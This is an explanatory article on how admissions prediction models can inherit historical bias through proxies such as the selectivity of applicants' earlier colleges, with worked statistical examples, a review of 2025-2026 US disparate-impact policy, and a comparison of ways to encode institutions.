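# Can admissions prediction models inherit historical bias through the selectivity of applicants' earlier institutions?

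## What is an admissions prediction model, and what is inherited bias?

An admissions prediction model is a statistical model that estimates an applicant's chance of admission from past applications and a committee's decisions on them. A university can use one to rank applications before anyone reads them, draw up a shortlist, or tell prospective applicants how likely they are to be admitted. Because the model imitates the committee's past decisions, it can also repeat their faults. If those decisions treated comparable applicants unequally, they contain historical bias, and a model that repeats the pattern on new applicants has inherited that bias.

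A model can inherit bias even if race and sex are left out of its data, because other parts of an application carry information about both. An applicant's earlier school or college is one of the most likely sources. Its institutional selectivity, meaning how hard it is to enter, may be real evidence of preparation. It may also appeal to a committee that simply likes famous names, and it may correlate with race, sex or social class. A model can pick up any of these, and they are hard to tell apart from the outside.

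### How a model learns from past files

Each past application becomes one row of a table. The columns that describe the applicant (grade average, test score, selectivity of the earlier institution) are the features. Another column holds the label, the outcome the model has to predict, which here is the committee's decision (1 for admission, 0 for rejection). Training adjusts the weights on the features to bring the predictions as close to the labels as possible.

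In logistic regression, one of the simplest and most common methods, the model adds up the weighted features into a score *z* and turns the score into a probability *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose that training has produced this score:

*z* = −9 + 2 × (grade average) + 1.5 × (selectivity, from 0 to 1) + 0.8 × (research experience, 1 or 0)

Two applicants both have a grade average of 3.8 and some research experience. One comes from a college with a selectivity of 0.9, the other from a college at 0.2. Their scores are 0.75 and −0.3, which makes their predicted probabilities of admission 68 and 43 percent. The training procedure set the weight on selectivity to 1.5 because, in the past files, applicants from selective colleges were admitted more often than others with the same grades and research experience. We can't tell from the weight why they were admitted more often.

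The procedure finds the model's weights by penalising bad guesses. For an applicant whom the committee admitted, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's predicted probability of admission. This is about 0.1 if *p* is 90 percent and 2.3 if it is 10 percent. For a rejected applicant, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). The computer adjusts the weights until the total penalty over all the training files stops falling. The penalty does not depend on whether a decision was fair, so fair and unfair decisions count equally.

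An admissions office can then rank new applicants by predicted probability, or set a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the applicant from the selective college reaches the shortlist and the other does not, even though their files are otherwise identical.

Developers hold back some of the past files to test the model. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, a study of how flaws in data lead to discrimination, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used 80 percent of each dataset for training, 10 percent for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 10 percent for the final test. In admissions, accuracy on test data can be misleading. If the committee was biased, the test files contain the same bias, and a model that reproduces it scores higher. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this by adding bias artificially to the training and validation data but not to the test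 data. An admissions office has only its own past decisions, with no unbiased version to compare them with.

A developer can also choose a different label, such as the grades students later earned. This removes the committee's opinion from the label, but grades exist only for students the committee admitted, a problem known as selective labels. Using later outcomes as labels also does not guarantee fair predictions. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025) reports that algorithms that predict these outcomes can underestimate the success of Black and Hispanic students, predicting failure for students who graduate.

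### What colleges used in 2025 and 2026

The term "AI in admissions" covers a lot of software that doesn't predict who will get in. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025), an Associated Press report, described Georgia Tech using AI to process transfer students' transcripts, Stony Brook University testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters, and the California Institute of Technology having a chatbot interview applicants about research projects they had submitted. An older system, GRADE, did predict this for doctoral applicants in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin.

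Virginia Tech used to have two people score each application essay. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that one person and one large language model now score each essay, and a second person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, told Gecker that the model was trained on past essays and the scoring rubric. The model supplies only an essay score, and admissions staff still make the final decision, but it could inherit bias much as an admissions prediction model could. If earlier readers tended to mark down a certain kind of applicant and the model learned to do the same, the two-point rule would not expose the bias when the current reader shared it, because the two scores would agree.

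The attraction is plain enough. Virginia Tech had 57,622 applications for about 7,000 places, and Espinoza put the saving at 8,000 hours or more.

Colleges also use prediction in the strict sense for recruitment and pricing. *Behind the Algorithm* (2026), a conference session at EDUCAUSE, the association for university technology staff, listed modelling "yield" (which admitted applicants will enrol) and financial aid among current uses. The House and Senate Judiciary Committees (2025) wrote to EAB, an enrolment company, about nonpublic algorithms for admissions and aid, but their concern was collusion between colleges and had little to do with bias.

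Ruby Bhattacharya, who chairs the admission practices committee of the National Association for College Admission Counseling, told Gecker that it was hard to gauge how many colleges do any of this. The James G. Martin Center, a conservative think tank on higher education, repeats a figure from the trade publication Inside Higher Ed that 50 percent of admissions offices use AI in review, but that could mean anything from entering transcript data to scoring applicants.

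The best recent survey of graduate admissions is Gooch and Haviland's *The Algorithm at the Gate* (2026), which polled members of the professional association for graduate enrolment staff in February 2025. About 31 percent of respondents never used AI in their jobs, and 13 percent used it daily. They rated letting AI judge an applicant's overall quality with no further human evaluation at 1.54 on a scale from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). About 73 percent expected AI to make evaluation easier within two to four years, and 71 percent disagreed that it would make admissions fairer. Only 206 of 1,207 members answered any of the questions, and they were self-selected, so the figures are better evidence of attitudes than of practice.

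On September 7, 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency, for firmer information on how, and how widely, colleges use AI in admissions and scholarship selection. It also asked how colleges check that the outputs are accurate and impartial toward applicants. The committee noted that some colleges publicly insist that humans make the decisions, while other reports suggest that some colleges use AI for final decisions or are considering it.

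Advocates have issued guidance without waiting for the audit. In May, Student Defense (2026), a legal group that represents students, published ten principles, including human accountability for every admissions decision and disclosure to applicants before they apply. According to Sanchez (2026), in *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI*, the group's September report, *Students at Stake*, lists bias among the main risks and offers college leaders questions to ask before they adopt a product. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) gives more practical advice, recommending a yearly audit of any AI system used in selection and a check for bias in its output.

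### Three meanings of "bias"

Such an audit needs a definition of bias, because people who call an admissions process biased can mean different things. They may mean unequal treatment, where a committee handles comparable applicants differently because of their group. They may mean unequal outcomes, where one group gets in at a lower rate, whatever the cause. Or they may mean unequal prior opportunity, where one group has had worse schooling and arrives less well prepared, and the committee judges that preparation accurately.

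Outcomes and opportunity can both be unequal even when a committee treats similar applicants alike. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. Earlier schooling has prepared 600 of the A applicants well, but only 300 of the B applicants. The committee ignores group and admits half of the well-prepared applicants and a tenth of the rest. It therefore admits 340 people from A and 220 from B.

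If the committee is harsher on group B and admits only 40 percent of its well-prepared applicants, the number admitted from B falls to 190. The gap in admission rates is then 15 percentage points, of which 12 come from the difference in preparation and 3 from the committee's harsher treatment of B. Only those 3 points are historical bias in the sense used here.

Ceccon and colleagues call this label bias and measure it with a "flip factor", the share of a disadvantaged group's positive labels that bias has turned negative. In the invented case, bias turned 30 of 220 positive labels negative, so the flip factor is about 14 percent. Ceccon and colleagues could set the flip factor because they injected the bias themselves. In real admissions files, nobody knows how many positive labels the group would have had without bias.

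Unequal opportunity is still harmful, and a college may well want to address it. But a model that rates well-prepared applicants higher is passing on the effects of unequal opportunity, which are different from a committee's unfairness and would remain even if the committee's old decisions were corrected.

The meaning of "comparable" also matters. Two applicants may have equal grades, but one may have earned them at a much more selective college. People who take selectivity as a sign of preparation will say the two are not comparable, while people who think committees favor prestige will say they are, and will count the difference in their chances as unfair. Much of the argument over earlier institutions is about this disagreement, and admissions data cannot settle it without an independent measure of preparation.

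### Proxies, and why withholding an attribute need not hide it

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. Social class often lacks this protection, but the same statistics apply to it. A group-blind model does not receive the protected attribute as a feature. Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that this omission is enough to make a model fair. Ceccon and colleagues consider the approach ineffective because the other features still encode the missing attribute.

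A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it in a model. For example, a first name on a résumé can be a proxy for sex. A person's browsing history can be a proxy that combines many features.

The selectivity of an applicant's earlier college can be a proxy for group membership even if it is not a good guide to any one person's group. In a hypothetical pool, 80 percent of applicants belong to group A and 20 percent to group B, and 40 percent of the A applicants but only 10 percent of the B applicants attended a highly selective college. An applicant from a highly selective college then has about a 6 percent chance of belonging to B (2 in 34), and any other applicant has about a 27 percent chance (18 in 66), compared with 20 percent for the whole pool. That shift is modest, but adding a home postcode, the parents'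 occupations and a list of activities may sharpen the estimate considerably.

To measure the combined strength of such features, Ceccon and colleagues train a second model to predict the protected attribute from everything else and record its AUC. This is the probability that the second model scores a randomly chosen member of the group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

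Proxy leakage occurs when a group-blind model receives group information through its other features. How much harm it does depends on the labels. Ceccon and colleagues found in experiments on seven datasets that proxies combined with label bias could be far more damaging than underrepresentation of the disadvantaged group in the training data, which usually gets more attention. The datasets covered subjects such as income, credit, reoffending and skin disease, but not admissions, so the result is a reason to look for the same combination in admissions data but doesn't prove that it exists there.

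The weight of 1.5 on selectivity in the earlier example could have arisen because the committee disfavoured group B, whose members seldom attended selective colleges, so that selectivity stood in for group. The committee may instead have preferred prestigious colleges for applicants of every group. Or students from selective colleges may have been better prepared in ways their grades didn't reflect. Each explanation would produce the same weight and lower group B's admission rate, but the model has inherited unequal treatment of group B only in the first case.

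### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the federal retreat

American law uses a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact is the disproportionate harm that a neutral-looking rule does to a group, whatever anyone intended. Disparate impact fits this problem best because a group-blind model can inherit historical bias even if no one at the university wants it to. The federal government was abandoning the disparate impact doctrine during 2025 and 2026.

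The main statute for race in admissions is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The statute does not mention effects, but the regulations under it did, and barred recipients from using criteria that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination". Their reach was already limited, because in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce them, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

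In April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to drop disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025. It argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, so rules about unintended effects went further than the statute. Separately, it argued that liability for unintended disparities pressures colleges to weigh race in order to avoid them, which in the department's view the Constitution forbids. The Department of Education, which oversees most colleges, announced the same change on July 23, 2026, effective the next day. It described the old rules as letting demographic data alone establish a violation, but in the usual form of the doctrine, a college could defend a criterion by showing a legitimate need for it.

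Sixty civil rights and education organizations called for the rule's reinstatement in a joint statement, included in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Nixon Peabody thought a court challenge was likely in *Department of Education ends disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026).

*DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) notes that some disparate-impact liability remains under state and local laws and federal employment law, and that unequal effects can still serve as evidence of intent. An applicant in December 2026 who suspects a model is biased therefore has to rely on state law or prove intent.

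The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), a July 29 memo from the Attorney General, defines "unlawful proxies" as neutral criteria that an institution intentionally uses as substitutes for race, sex or another protected characteristic. One example is "Geographic or Institutional Targeting", which means aiming recruitment at places or institutions chosen mainly for their racial or ethnic make-up.

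The memo also includes non-binding advice to evaluate neutral criteria for proxy effects before adopting them. Lawyers at Pillsbury found it awkward that the department advised colleges in July to examine the racial effects of neutral criteria, then dropped liability for those effects in December. Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie (2025), in *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, add that the department must now prove intent even when it relies on its own proxy theory.

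Criteria based on an applicant's earlier institution face objections from two sides. Civil rights groups object to neutral policies that harm minority students, and their objection applies readily to a bonus for selective colleges if some groups seldom reach those colleges. The Justice Department has the reverse worry, that a college will favour certain institutions as a covert way of favouring certain races. The James G. Martin Center extends this worry to software, arguing that administrators could use AI to conceal diversity preferences from the courts. Both complaints can be right, since a model can reward selectivity or reward schools picked for their racial make-up, and these have opposite effects.

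Recent federal findings on admissions have followed the second complaint. On October 1, 2026, the Justice Department announced that the UCLA law school had discriminated against white and Asian applicants (Sanchez, 2026, *DOJ Accuses UCLA Law School of Discrimination in Admissions*). The department objected to essay prompts that it believed the school had designed to reveal applicants' race. It also accused the school of rejecting white and Asian applicants whose exam scores matched those of admitted Black and Hispanic applicants. This charge of unequal treatment depends on the assumption that applicants with equal exam scores are comparable.

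As written, the July 2025 definition covers criteria meant to disadvantage a group as well as those meant to help one. It fits poorly with a weight derived from past decisions during training, because nobody chose that weight for its racial effect. If a college learned of the effect and kept the feature, that might be evidence of intent, but a court would have to decide.

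## How does past bias reach a model that never sees group membership?

If past decisions depended on group membership, and a model is trained on them without group membership as an input, the weights on features that correlate with group will include part of its effect. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Suppose 1,000 people with the same grades apply, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Sixty percent of the A applicants (480 people) and 20 percent of the B applicants (40 people) attended a selective college. The committee ignored where applicants went to college and admitted 30 percent of A (240 people) and 20 percent of B (40 people), so the whole 10-point gap is historical bias.

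### How the penalty moves to another feature

A developer now deletes the group column and trains a model on the only remaining feature, the type of college. The model's best prediction for each applicant is the past admission rate for their type of college. The committee admitted 152 of the 520 applicants from selective colleges (144 from A and 8 from B), or 29.2 percent. It admitted 128 of the other 480 (96 from A and 32 from B), or 26.7 percent. The model therefore scores applicants from selective colleges about 2.6 percentage points higher, although the committee never considered college type.

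The difference comes from the make-up of the two pools. B applicants are 7.7 percent of those from selective colleges and 33.3 percent of the rest. If we take 7.7 percent of the 10-point penalty away from 30, we get 29.2. Taking away 33.3 percent of it gives 26.7. In general:

*blind score* = *f*(*x*) − *g* × P(B | *x*)

Here *x* is everything the model receives about an applicant, and *f*(*x*) is the chance the committee gave an A applicant with those features. The penalty for belonging to B is *g*, and P(B | *x*) is the share of B members among applicants with the same features. The committee penalized only B applicants, but the model spreads that penalty across all applicants in proportion to P(B | *x*). It removes most of the penalty for a B applicant from a selective college and applies a third of it to an A applicant from an unselective one.

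Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, give the same algebra for insurance. A price that ignores a protected attribute equals the average of the prices for each group, weighted by the probability that the customer belongs to that group given their other details. The price therefore includes an implicit inference about group membership, even though no separate step of the calculation estimates it.

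For linear models there is an older textbook version, which Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, applies to discrimination. Leaving out a group variable *s* shifts the weight on a remaining feature *x* by

*β* × Cov(*x*, *s*) / Var(*x*)

where *β* is the true effect of group, Cov(*x*, *s*) measures how far the feature and group vary together, and Var(*x*) is the variance of the feature. In the invented population this is −10 × (−0.064 / 0.2496), or the same 2.6 points. Žliobaitė's own example is a fictitious society that pays 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, and takes 500 away from immigrants. Fitted to ten people without the ethnicity column, the model starts at 602 and adds 128 a year. It overpays for education because natives in the example have more of it.

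The shift in the feature's weight disappears only if group had no effect on past decisions or if the feature does not vary with group. More data does not help, because the extra files contain the same pattern and the model estimates the wrong weight more precisely.

Both formulas assume that the penalty is the same number of points for every B applicant. In logistic regression, a constant penalty applies to the score *z* before it is converted to a probability, so the penalty in points varies and is largest for borderline applicants. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) calculate that a shift of 0.75 in *z* separates 90 percent from 95 percent, but also 50 percent from 68 percent.

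A committee may also be harsh toward only some members of a group. If it penalised only those B applicants who came from selective colleges, a blind model would give lower scores to all applicants from those colleges, most of whom would belong to A. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, point out that in such cases the average gap between groups can move in the unexpected direction when the other features only partly reveal group.

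### How much of the gap survives

The blind model gives A applicants an average score of 28.2 percent and B applicants 27.2 percent. That gap is 1.0 point, compared with the committee's 10 points, so about nine-tenths of the bias is gone from the average scores.

The surviving fraction has a simple interpretation. Everyone's score starts from 30, so the two averages can differ only because P(B | *x*) is higher for typical B applicants than for typical A applicants. It averages about 28 percent among the B applicants and 18 percent among the A applicants. That difference, 0.103 before rounding, equals R-squared, the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. So if nothing else separates the groups:

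*gap in average scores* = *g* × R²

R-squared is also the variance of P(B | *x*) divided by P(B) × (1 − P(B)), here 0.0164 / 0.16, which is again 0.103. The equality is not specific to admissions. Gleiss (2025), in *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency*, illustrates it with 578 hospital patients who had Covid-19. A model using only age gave the patients who died an average predicted risk of 33.1 percent and the survivors 11.5 percent. The difference was about 22 percentage points, and age explained 23 percent of the variation in deaths. The two figures differ slightly because the equality is exact only when the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the actual rates.

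R-squared can be small even when AUC is well above chance. In the invented population, college type predicts group with an AUC of 0.70 but passes on only a tenth of the penalty. The formula is also consistent with Ceccon and colleagues' finding that proxies and label bias do the most damage together. Because *g* multiplies R-squared, the model inherits no penalty if past decisions were unbiased or if no feature varies with group, however large the other factor is.

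Withholding group membership helps somewhat, which computer scientists tend to obscure when they dismiss "fairness through unawareness". Höltgen and Oliver trained pairs of models, with and without the protected attribute, on US census data about income and employment and on Swiss data about unemployed people. Removing the attribute cut the gap between groups in favourable classifications by roughly 15 to 80 percent, and accuracy never fell by as much as 1 percent. In the census data, the reduction was generally smaller for race, at around 20 percent, than for sex, so most of the racial gap remained. None of the labels recorded a committee's decisions, and some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in education or work history rather than a past penalty that the model picked up through other variables.

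### How weak features add up

An admissions file contains far more than the type of college, and leakage depends on the R-squared of all its features combined.

Suppose a fifth of applicants belong to B, and every feature differs between the groups by only a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). Suppose also that the features are normally distributed and independent within each group. A linear model would then leak as follows.

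| Number of features | AUC for predicting group | R² | What survives of a 10-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.6% | 0.06 points |
| 25 | 0.76 | 14% | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 0.92 | 39% | 3.9 points |
| 400 | above 0.99 | 72% | 7.2 points |

Each column in this table would look harmless to someone checking the features one at a time. Columns in real data overlap (a home postcode and a parent's occupation both reflect income), so a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred independent ones. But an application essay can supply thousands of features if a model uses its words as inputs.

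Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, which means that other columns in the data still contain the deleted attribute between them. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues described it early on in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which uses university admission as its first example of classification. In an appendix called "Catalog of Evils", they warn that group membership may be "embedded holographically" in months or years of a person's online history. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost surely fails to hide that a man is gay, because an earlier, informal study had predicted this from the preferences of his male friends. They add that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody recognises it.

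Ceccon and colleagues trace the idea further back, to work by Pedreschi and colleagues in 2008, and also credit Barocas and Selbst and Hardt and colleagues, who wrote about it in 2016. The practice is older. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to neighbourhoods because of who lives there, used an address in place of race. Dwork and colleagues also list a broader form, in which the excluded segment only has to contain a higher proportion of the group than the population does. Less selective colleges in the invented population fit that description. Two-thirds of their applicants belong to A, but B's share is still well above its 20 percent share of the pool.

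*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that with enough features, a model denied the protected attribute reconstructs it from the rest and makes essentially the same predictions as before. In the terms used above, R-squared approaches 1 and the whole penalty remains. It would be hard to list in advance all the features that reveal a protected attribute. In one of the chapter's examples, photographs of the retina predict sex with very high accuracy.

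The chapter makes an exception for small sets of features that researchers have chosen to be roughly independent of each other, because these may not encode group membership well. This exception could matter in admissions, because a model given only grades, a test score and one selectivity index has much less information about group membership than one that also receives essays, addresses and lists of activities. Only data on real application files can show how close they come to the bottom row of the table.

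### Why ranking amplifies a small leak

Even a one-point gap in average scores can affect who is admitted, because admissions offices usually have a fixed number of places and fill them from the top of a ranked list.

If the blind model fills the same 280 places, they all go to applicants from selective colleges, because all 520 of those applicants score 29.2 and everyone else scores 26.7. Ties are broken by lot. B applicants make up 40 of the 520, so they can expect 7.7 percent of the places, or about 22, compared with 14.3 percent (40 places) under the biased committee and 20 percent under a fair one. The expected admission rates are 32.3 percent for A and 10.8 percent for B. That gap is more than twice the committee's, even though the gap between the two groups' average scores was only a tenth of the committee's.

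This happens because a ranking uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. A lead of 2.6 points puts applicants from selective colleges first, and a lead of 0.1 would do the same. The committee had admitted 128 people from the less selective colleges, whereas selecting by rank admits none.

A cut-off discards the distances in the same way. Höltgen and Oliver show that the gap in selections depends on how many people in each group cross the line, while the gap in average scores depends on how far everyone's score moves. To show how loosely the two gaps are connected, they use four equally common types of person, whose true chances of success are 40, 40, 55 and 70 percent. Three calibrated models combine these types differently. With a cut-off at 50 percent, one model selects one type, another selects two, and the third, which gives everyone the overall average of 51.25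 percent, selects all four.

The invented population exaggerates the effect, because its applicants differ in nothing but college. Real scores also vary with grades, tests and much else, and then a shift of 2.6 points changes the outcome only for people near the cut-off. Suppose these other things spread the scores in a bell curve, equally for both groups, and the model again fills 280 places by rank:

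| How the places are filled | Admission rate, A | Admission rate, B | B's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past committee | 30.0% | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| Model, no other variation in scores | 32.3% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| Model, standard deviation of 2 points | 31.0% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Model, standard deviation of 10 points | 28.7% | 25.3% | 18.0% |

In the last row, the ranking still amplifies the leak, from 1.0 points in average scores to 3.4 in admission rates, but B does better than it did under the committee. Whether a ranked list is worse for B than the committee it imitates therefore depends on how large the leak is relative to the spread of scores among applicants. The list is worst for B where applicants are otherwise nearly indistinguishable, as they may be at the crowded top of a competitive pool.

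Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give a similar example from recruitment. Three men and three women apply for a software job. The share of employers who would find each applicant relevant falls from 80 percent to 75 in one-point steps, with the men first, so the men average three points more than the women. Under a standard formula for how quickly employers' attention falls off down a list, the men get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, where the top place counts as 1. (Singh and Joachims describe this as 30 percent less exposure.) They add in a footnote that the women's disadvantage in relevance might itself come from bias among 3 percent of employers, so a few biased employers could determine the order of the whole list.

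They propose probabilistic rankings, which vary the order at random within limits so that candidates with similar scores share the good positions. The invented population shows why this would work. If the university admitted each applicant by lottery, with the model's score as the probability of admission, it would still admit about 280 people, and B's share would be 19.4 percent. Since the scores would be the same as before, the comparison shows that the damage comes from how they are used. I doubt many universities would accept that much chance in their decisions.

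It also explains how Höltgen and Oliver can find that blindness helps even though ranking appears to undo the benefit. They compare the blind model with one that receives the protected attribute. Here, that model would score every A applicant at 30 and every B applicant at 20, so it would fill all 280 places from A. The blind model's 7.7 percent is better for B than zero, but worse than the committee's result.

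A model can reliably learn a difference this small only from a large number of past decisions. With 1,000 files, random variation in the committee's decisions gives the 2.6-point difference a standard error of about 2.8 points, so there is nearly a one-in-five chance that the less selective colleges would come out ahead in the training data. In that case, the ranked list would fill entirely from those colleges, and a third of the places would go to B.

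### A committee that simply likes selective colleges

A different committee might ignore group and admit 20 percent of applicants from ordinary colleges and 40 percent from selective ones, whether they belong to A or B. It would admit 32 percent of A and 24 percent of B, because A applicants are three times as likely to have attended a selective college.

A blind model trained on these decisions predicts 40 percent for selective colleges and 20 percent for the others. Its average scores are 32 for A and 24 for B, so it copies the whole 8-point gap. Nothing has diluted the gap this time. The penalty in the first case depended on group, which the model could see only dimly through P(B | *x*). The bonus depends on college, which the model sees perfectly. In the formula the bonus belongs to *f*(*x*), and the gap in average scores becomes:

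*difference between the groups' average f*(*x*) + *g* × R²

The model trained on the decisions of the committee with the smaller gap therefore has the larger gap, 8 points against 1. A committee with both the taste and the prejudice would have a gap of 18 points, and the blind model would reproduce 9 of them. A ranked list would hide the difference between the first two models, because it would take everyone from selective colleges under either committee, and B would get 7.7 percent of the places both times.

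In this second case, the committee preferred selective colleges, and the model has learned that preference rather than using selectivity as a proxy for group. Adding group membership to the model's inputs would not change its predictions, because group explains nothing more about the committee's decisions once the model has the type of college. The preference still disadvantages Group B, and one can object to it for that reason or because it rewards a college's name. But either objection is to the criterion itself, so hiding group membership would not answer it.

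### When selectivity is a real signal

A third committee cares only about preparation. All applicants have the same grades, so it judges preparation from letters and interviews, which are not in the model's data. It admits half of the well-prepared applicants and a tenth of the rest. Suppose that, regardless of group, 75 percent of applicants from selective colleges are well prepared, compared with 25 percent of those from other colleges. The committee then admits 40 percent of applicants from selective colleges and 20 percent of the others.

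Those decisions are the same as the ones made by the committee that liked prestige. The admission rates match for each type of college and for each group within it, so training a model on either set of files gives the same model, and no analysis of the decisions can tell the two cases apart. If the committee liked prestige, the model's 20-point weight on selectivity passes on snobbery. Otherwise it passes on a fair estimate of preparation, and the 8-point gap comes from unequal prior opportunity, since B applicants seldom reached the colleges that prepare people well.

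The first committee's bias against group B is easier to detect if someone recorded group membership. Within each type of college, the committee's admission rate was 30 percent for A and 20 percent for B. A model trained with the group column assigns the 10-point penalty to that column, and the weight on selectivity falls to zero. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes comparing models trained with and without the attribute as a common way to measure a proxy. It warns that the comparison becomes unreliable when the proxy and the attribute carry nearly the same information. Ridge regression, which discourages large weights, may then split the weight evenly between the two. Lasso, a related method that sets many weights to zero, may drop either one.

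If group membership isn't recorded, the first committee's files show only the two figures, 29.2 and 26.7 percent. A slight preference for selective colleges would produce the same figures, and so would a difference of about 6 percentage points in the share of well-prepared applicants.

In this population, a large weight on selectivity cannot be mainly an indirect penalty on B. Even if the first committee had rejected every B applicant, the admission rate for applicants from selective colleges would have been only 38 percent higher than for the others, because B is a minority of both pools. A rate of 40 percent is double a rate of 20 percent, so a gap that large must reflect some taste for selective colleges or some real signal. This argument requires only the approximate group make-up of each type of college, but it is weaker if other features in the model also vary with group.

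*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes two opposite errors that analysts can make when they use regression to measure discrimination. If they leave out a legitimate factor that correlates with group, they mistake its effect for discrimination. If they control for a proxy, they usually underestimate discrimination, because the regression attributes it to the proxy. One analyst might treat a zip code as a proxy and another as legitimate information, and the same is true of an applicant's earlier college. With the second or third committee, an analyst who controls for selectivity finds no gap between A and B, and one who doesn't finds a gap of 8 points. Which result is right depends on whether selectivity deserved the weight it was given, which is the question the regression was meant to answer.

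*Classification* adds a worse case for the analyst, in which a decision-maker with bad intentions requires too much education because education is unevenly distributed between groups. Controlling for education would then hide the means of discrimination. A committee could favor selective colleges for the same reason, and its files would look like those of the other two committees.

Developers who have the group column can partly repair this. Žliobaitė recommends training the model with group included, so that the penalty attaches to group and not to other features, and then replacing the group term with the same constant for everyone. Lindholm and colleagues do the equivalent by averaging each person's predictions over a fixed mix of groups, and their neural network can learn to do this when group is known for only some customers. After the first committee, the repair gives every applicant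 in the invented population a score of 28 percent, which removes the leak. After the second or third, it leaves the 20 points for a selective college unchanged. A common test for every applicant, including those the committee rejected, could provide the independent measure of preparation needed to judge whether those points are justified.

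## How is an applicant's earlier institution turned into a number?

An application gives the name of the applicant's earlier college. A model can't multiply a name by a weight, so a developer first has to replace it with one or more numbers. Computer scientists call this encoding. The choice of encoding determines whose past judgements of a college enter the model, and how much of a committee's bias against a group enters with them.

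### Five encodings

| Encoding | Source of the college's value | History it carries | A college with no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column per college | Committee's past decisions on its applicants, allowing for their other features | This committee's view of the college, and any bias against the people who apply from it | Has no column |
| Published index | Grades, class rank and test scores of its entering students, and its admission rate | Unequal schooling before college, and the choices of other admissions offices | Has no rating |
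| Average entrance score | Test scores of its entering students | Unequal schooling and access to tutoring | Has no score |
| Faculty reputation list | Professors' opinions | Their knowledge of colleges and their taste for prestige | Goes in the bottom category |
| Past admission rate | Committee's past decisions on its applicants, with no allowance for anything else | Everything that affected those decisions | Gets a default value |

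"One-hot" encoding gives each college its own column, so each applicant has a single 1 among hundreds of zeros. Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* that most of these columns are rarely used and that the method can't handle a category missing from the training data. "Target encoding" replaces each category with the average label of its members, which here is the past admission rate of applicants from each college, and fits any number of colleges into one column.

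The best-known published index comes from *Barron's Profiles of American Colleges*, a commercial guidebook. According to Vanderbilt University's *Barron's designates Vanderbilt among 'most competitive'* (2002), the guide then rated more than 1,650 US colleges and put 64 in its top category. Those 64 generally wanted students from the top 10 to 20 percent of their high school class, with grade averages of B+ or better and median SAT scores of at least 655. Many admitted fewer than a third of applicants. Such a rating describes what students had achieved by about age 18, so for a doctoral applicant it doesn't measure what the college taught them. The rating can also be old. The National Science Foundation's *Barron's Admissions Competitiveness Index 1972-2014*, a catalogue entry for the research files, lists ratings for six years, the latest from 2014.

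Young and Caballero (2019), in *Using machine learning to understand physics graduate school admissions*, used Barron's ratings to model doctoral admissions at a public university in the Midwest. They thought a college's name would be useless to an algorithm, so they replaced it with the college's Barron's rating, its region, whether it was public or private, the type and size of its physics program, and whether it was a minority-serving institution. The physics department had recorded no demographics, because state law forbade preferences by race or sex. But minority-serving status describes a college by the students it serves, so it is about as direct a proxy for race as any fact about a college can be. A model with only grades and the physics test score predicted as well as one with all the college columns.

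Average entrance scores give a finer scale than a handful of categories, but many colleges have stopped requiring the tests. In *Options for Replacing Standardized Test Scores for Researchers and Rankers*, Kelchen, who compiles *Washington Monthly*'s college rankings, looks for substitutes. Kelchen notes that Barron's has few categories and they seldom change, that colleges can lower their admission rate by attracting applicants who have no interest in attending, and that some colleges have rated themselves far above their competitors in reputation surveys. One of Kelchen's suggestions is to use the socioeconomic and racial make-up of the student body, because it correlates with test scores. That correlation means a college's average score can also stand in for the make-up of its student body.

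Large language models process the college's name as text, so they do not need this kind of encoding. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites hiring research in which bias toward prestigious education persisted even where training had reduced demographic bias.

### Why a finer encoding can leak more

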